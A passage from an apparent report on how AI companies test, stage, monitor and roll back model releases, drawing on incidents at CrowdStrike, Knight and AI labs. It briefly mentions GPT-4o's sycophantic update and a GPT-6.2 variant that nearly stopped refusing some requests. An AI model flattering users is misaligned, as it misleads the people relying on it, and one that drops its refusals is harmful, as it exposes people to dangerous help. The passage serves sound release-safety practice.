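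Rare faults are more likely to appear in the larger stage of a release. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day and an 86% chance of appearing over the next two days. If one such failure could kill someone, the company can't rely on a staged release to find it.

What users ask for may also change during the test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one. The company can reduce the problem by comparing users of the new and old versions during the same hours. Alibaba's engineers do this when they update their serving software. They compare the two versions' error rates, abnormal outputs, speed and computing use, and pause the release if the new version is worse.

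A company can choose its first users rather than sample them at random. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying customers to follow within days. Restricting access limits what attackers can do with a model that is good at hacking. But selected organisations may use the model very differently from the public, so the company learns less from a first stage without problems about what will happen in the next one.

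### Emergency changes

A safety fix should go out before full testing only if the system is causing or about to cause serious harm, and a rollback would be too slow or wouldn't remove the fault. The GPT-4o update met the first condition and arguably the second. OpenAI says the full rollback took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable, while its edit to the system prompt took effect much sooner.

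An urgent fix should change as little as possible. Switching off a tool or blocking a type of request usually has more predictable effects than retraining the model. The team should check that the fix works and that the system still answers harmless requests. These checks may take an hour. Two people must still approve the fix, and the team can still release it to 1% of users for 15 minutes first, since a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's might show up in that time.

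The fix also needs an expiry date. For a chatbot, 72 hours might be reasonable, because automated tests can run overnight and human testers need a day or two. Full testing should start the same day. If it hasn't finished when the fix expires, the company should switch off the affected feature, or the person who approves launches should sign one short extension and give a reason. Nobody should be able to add unrelated changes to the fix.

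Companies should reserve this route for emergencies. CrowdStrike had created its fast channel to respond to new threats, but it released the July 19 file "as part of regular operations", to collect information about possible new attack methods. The file could have waited for a staged release, but CrowdStrike sent all files of that kind through the fast channel.

The company should also decide beforehand who may turn the system off, and when. Knight had no such instructions, so its staff searched for the cause while the servers continued to trade. If hospitals depend on an AI system, turning it off may also do harm, so the company should agree with them on what to use instead.

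### Which steps AI companies have tested in practice

Much of this procedure comes from other industries. AI releases provide some evidence for most of the steps, but it varies in strength:

| Step | Evidence from AI releases | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the candidate | Weak: OpenAI trained o1 further after some tests, with no known harm | The Hyatt walkways, whose design changed after approval |
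| Recording it and comparing the release | Moderate: xAI's bot ran with a prompt that the company hadn't intended | Knight's eighth server |
| Testing the changed system | Strong: SecureBio found that a GPT-6.2 variant had almost stopped refusing some requests | CrowdStrike's untested input |
| Approval by someone who can say no | Moderate: OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Knight's unchecked installation |
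| Staged release | Mixed: a trial with users made GPT-4o's faulty update look good | CrowdStrike's unstaged file |
| Monitoring and rollback | Moderate: OpenAI and Anthropic both reversed bad updates, after days of use | Knight's unread emails and failed rollback |

Testing has the strongest evidence because several tests have found faults in actual AI systems. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) ran tests for particular risks on several versions of language models and found declines that did not show in overall scores. They propose that businesses using another company's model block an update until it passes such tests.

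A test that can block a release is harder to evaluate. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one for a language-model application. In 38 evaluations, it approved 36 and rejected two, and none of the approved versions failed a later evaluation. This is limited evidence that the test works, because the two rejections came first and it approved everything after them. The later versions may all have been good, or the test may have been too lenient to reject a bad one.

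OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026) shows that someone inside an AI company can stop a planned launch, but not that this will happen when the commercial cost is higher. Jackson approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. An outside regulator could hold the veto for the most dangerous models, though it couldn't realistically review every change to a prompt.

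Staged release is standard for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* reports little formal study of its use for AI models whose data keep shifting. Crashes are easy to notice during a staged release, but extra stages would not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy unless OpenAI had been measuring it.

### What the procedure costs

In the worked example, the company loses two days and pays the higher running costs until the next release. The automated tests are fairly cheap, since running 3,000 prompts on each of three new configurations requires 9,000 answers. The two days of work by red teamers and clinicians cost more.

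A company can save computation by rerunning only the tests that a change might affect, which is the aim of *CASPER* (2026). But it might choose the wrong tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small fixed set of tests that covers the main uses and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model, prompts or document retrieval method changes, or when the documents themselves change substantially. The company could run this set every time and add any other tests that the change might affect.

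The procedure can also be lighter for less dangerous systems. Burugupalli and colleagues score an agent's risk by multiplying its autonomy rating (1 to 10) by factors for how hard its actions are to undo and to understand, and how much they could affect patients. A transparent assistant that only makes recommendations, which are easy to reverse and can't affect patients, scores 5, or "moderate". An equally transparent agent that carries out approved actions scores about 13 (7 × 1.5 × 1.25), or "high", if those actions are hard to undo and indirectly affect patients. The factors are only illustrative, but a company could use similar scores to decide how long each stage lasts.

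A slow procedure encourages teams to save up changes and release them together, which makes a failure harder to trace. Even when changes are released weeks apart, their effects can be hard to tell apart. The three changes to Anthropic's coding tool affected different parts of its traffic at different times, and their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made one of the bugs harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

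Teams will also be tempted to call their changes minor, so the company should fully test a random sample of the changes labeled minor. Frequent, fixed release dates would reduce both temptations, because a team that can release its change next week has less reason to squeeze it into this week's launch.
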